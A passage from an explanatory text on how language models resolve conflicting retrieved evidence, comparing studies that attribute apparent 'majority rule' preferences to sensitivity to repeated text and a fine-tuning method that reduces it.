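Studies of language models that answer from retrieved documents have reported the opposite preference. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 sets of 5, 10 or 20 passages and varied the ratio of truthful to misleading passages between 2:0 and 0:2. The model tended to follow whichever evidence was more frequent, a tendency they called "majority rule".

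The experiment doesn't fully justify the name, because an average over many questions can't distinguish a vote from a proportional response, as with GPT-J's partly false labels. The questions also concerned real facts, some of which the model knew. Frequency was evidently not the only influence. In a related test with equal numbers of truthful and misleading passages, the model's answers contained on average 43% of the words of the correct answer and 50% of those of the false one. ChatGPT had written the misleading passages, and they may have been clearer or more relevant than the retrieved ones.

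When most documents support a claim, that claim usually also appears more often in the text. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated these effects in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used invented people, buildings and events, so the models had no stored answer, and presented the conflicting facts in tables with named sources. When a government source contradicted one social media user, the models generally preferred the government's version. The researchers then strengthened support for the user's version in three ways and measured how much the models' probabilities changed.

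| Support for the social media version | Average change, in percentage points | Version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 | Social media |

Printing the table twice had almost the same effect whether the second copy came from another user or from the same one. Adding a second user without a second copy changed little. The apparent majority vote among sources is therefore mostly a response to repeated text. The researchers tried every order of the tables, so a preference for one position can't explain the result.

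Extra training can also change how a model responds to repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same probabilities whether or not a table was repeated. Together with a prompt about the credibility of sources, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, including for types of source that had not appeared in the extra training.

An earlier study suggests where the response comes from. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The effect doesn't depend on meaning, since it also occurred with sentences of random tokens. It persisted when the researchers kept only two tokens of a sentence and replaced the rest with new random tokens each time.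 After several repetitions, the probability of the second kept token rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent and to 0.2 if they were further apart.

Yan and colleagues then counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model trained on such text therefore makes better predictions if it assigns a higher probability to words that have appeared more often. In the artificial language, the repeated value was almost never the answer to the question, so training rewarded assigning it a lower probability.

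The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other directly, and Liao and Liang describe the comparison as loose. In their documents, later statements replace earlier ones, so a repeated value is out of date once a different one follows it. The retrieved passages and tables had no such order, and agreement between independent sources would be a good reason to believe a claim, although printing one source's table twice would not be. The repeated false capitals in the previous section also had no later correction.

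The arithmetic puzzle is closer to the tables, since nothing in the prompt indicates that a later line replaces an earlier one. But its three additions are separate pieces of evidence, whereas the second copy of a table adds nothing new. Replacing two of the additions with copies of the first would test whether this difference affects a model's answer. The copies should weaken the majority if the model counts distinct examples of a rule, but strengthen the literal pattern if it responds to repeated text, perhaps so much that it answers 14 regardless of the question.
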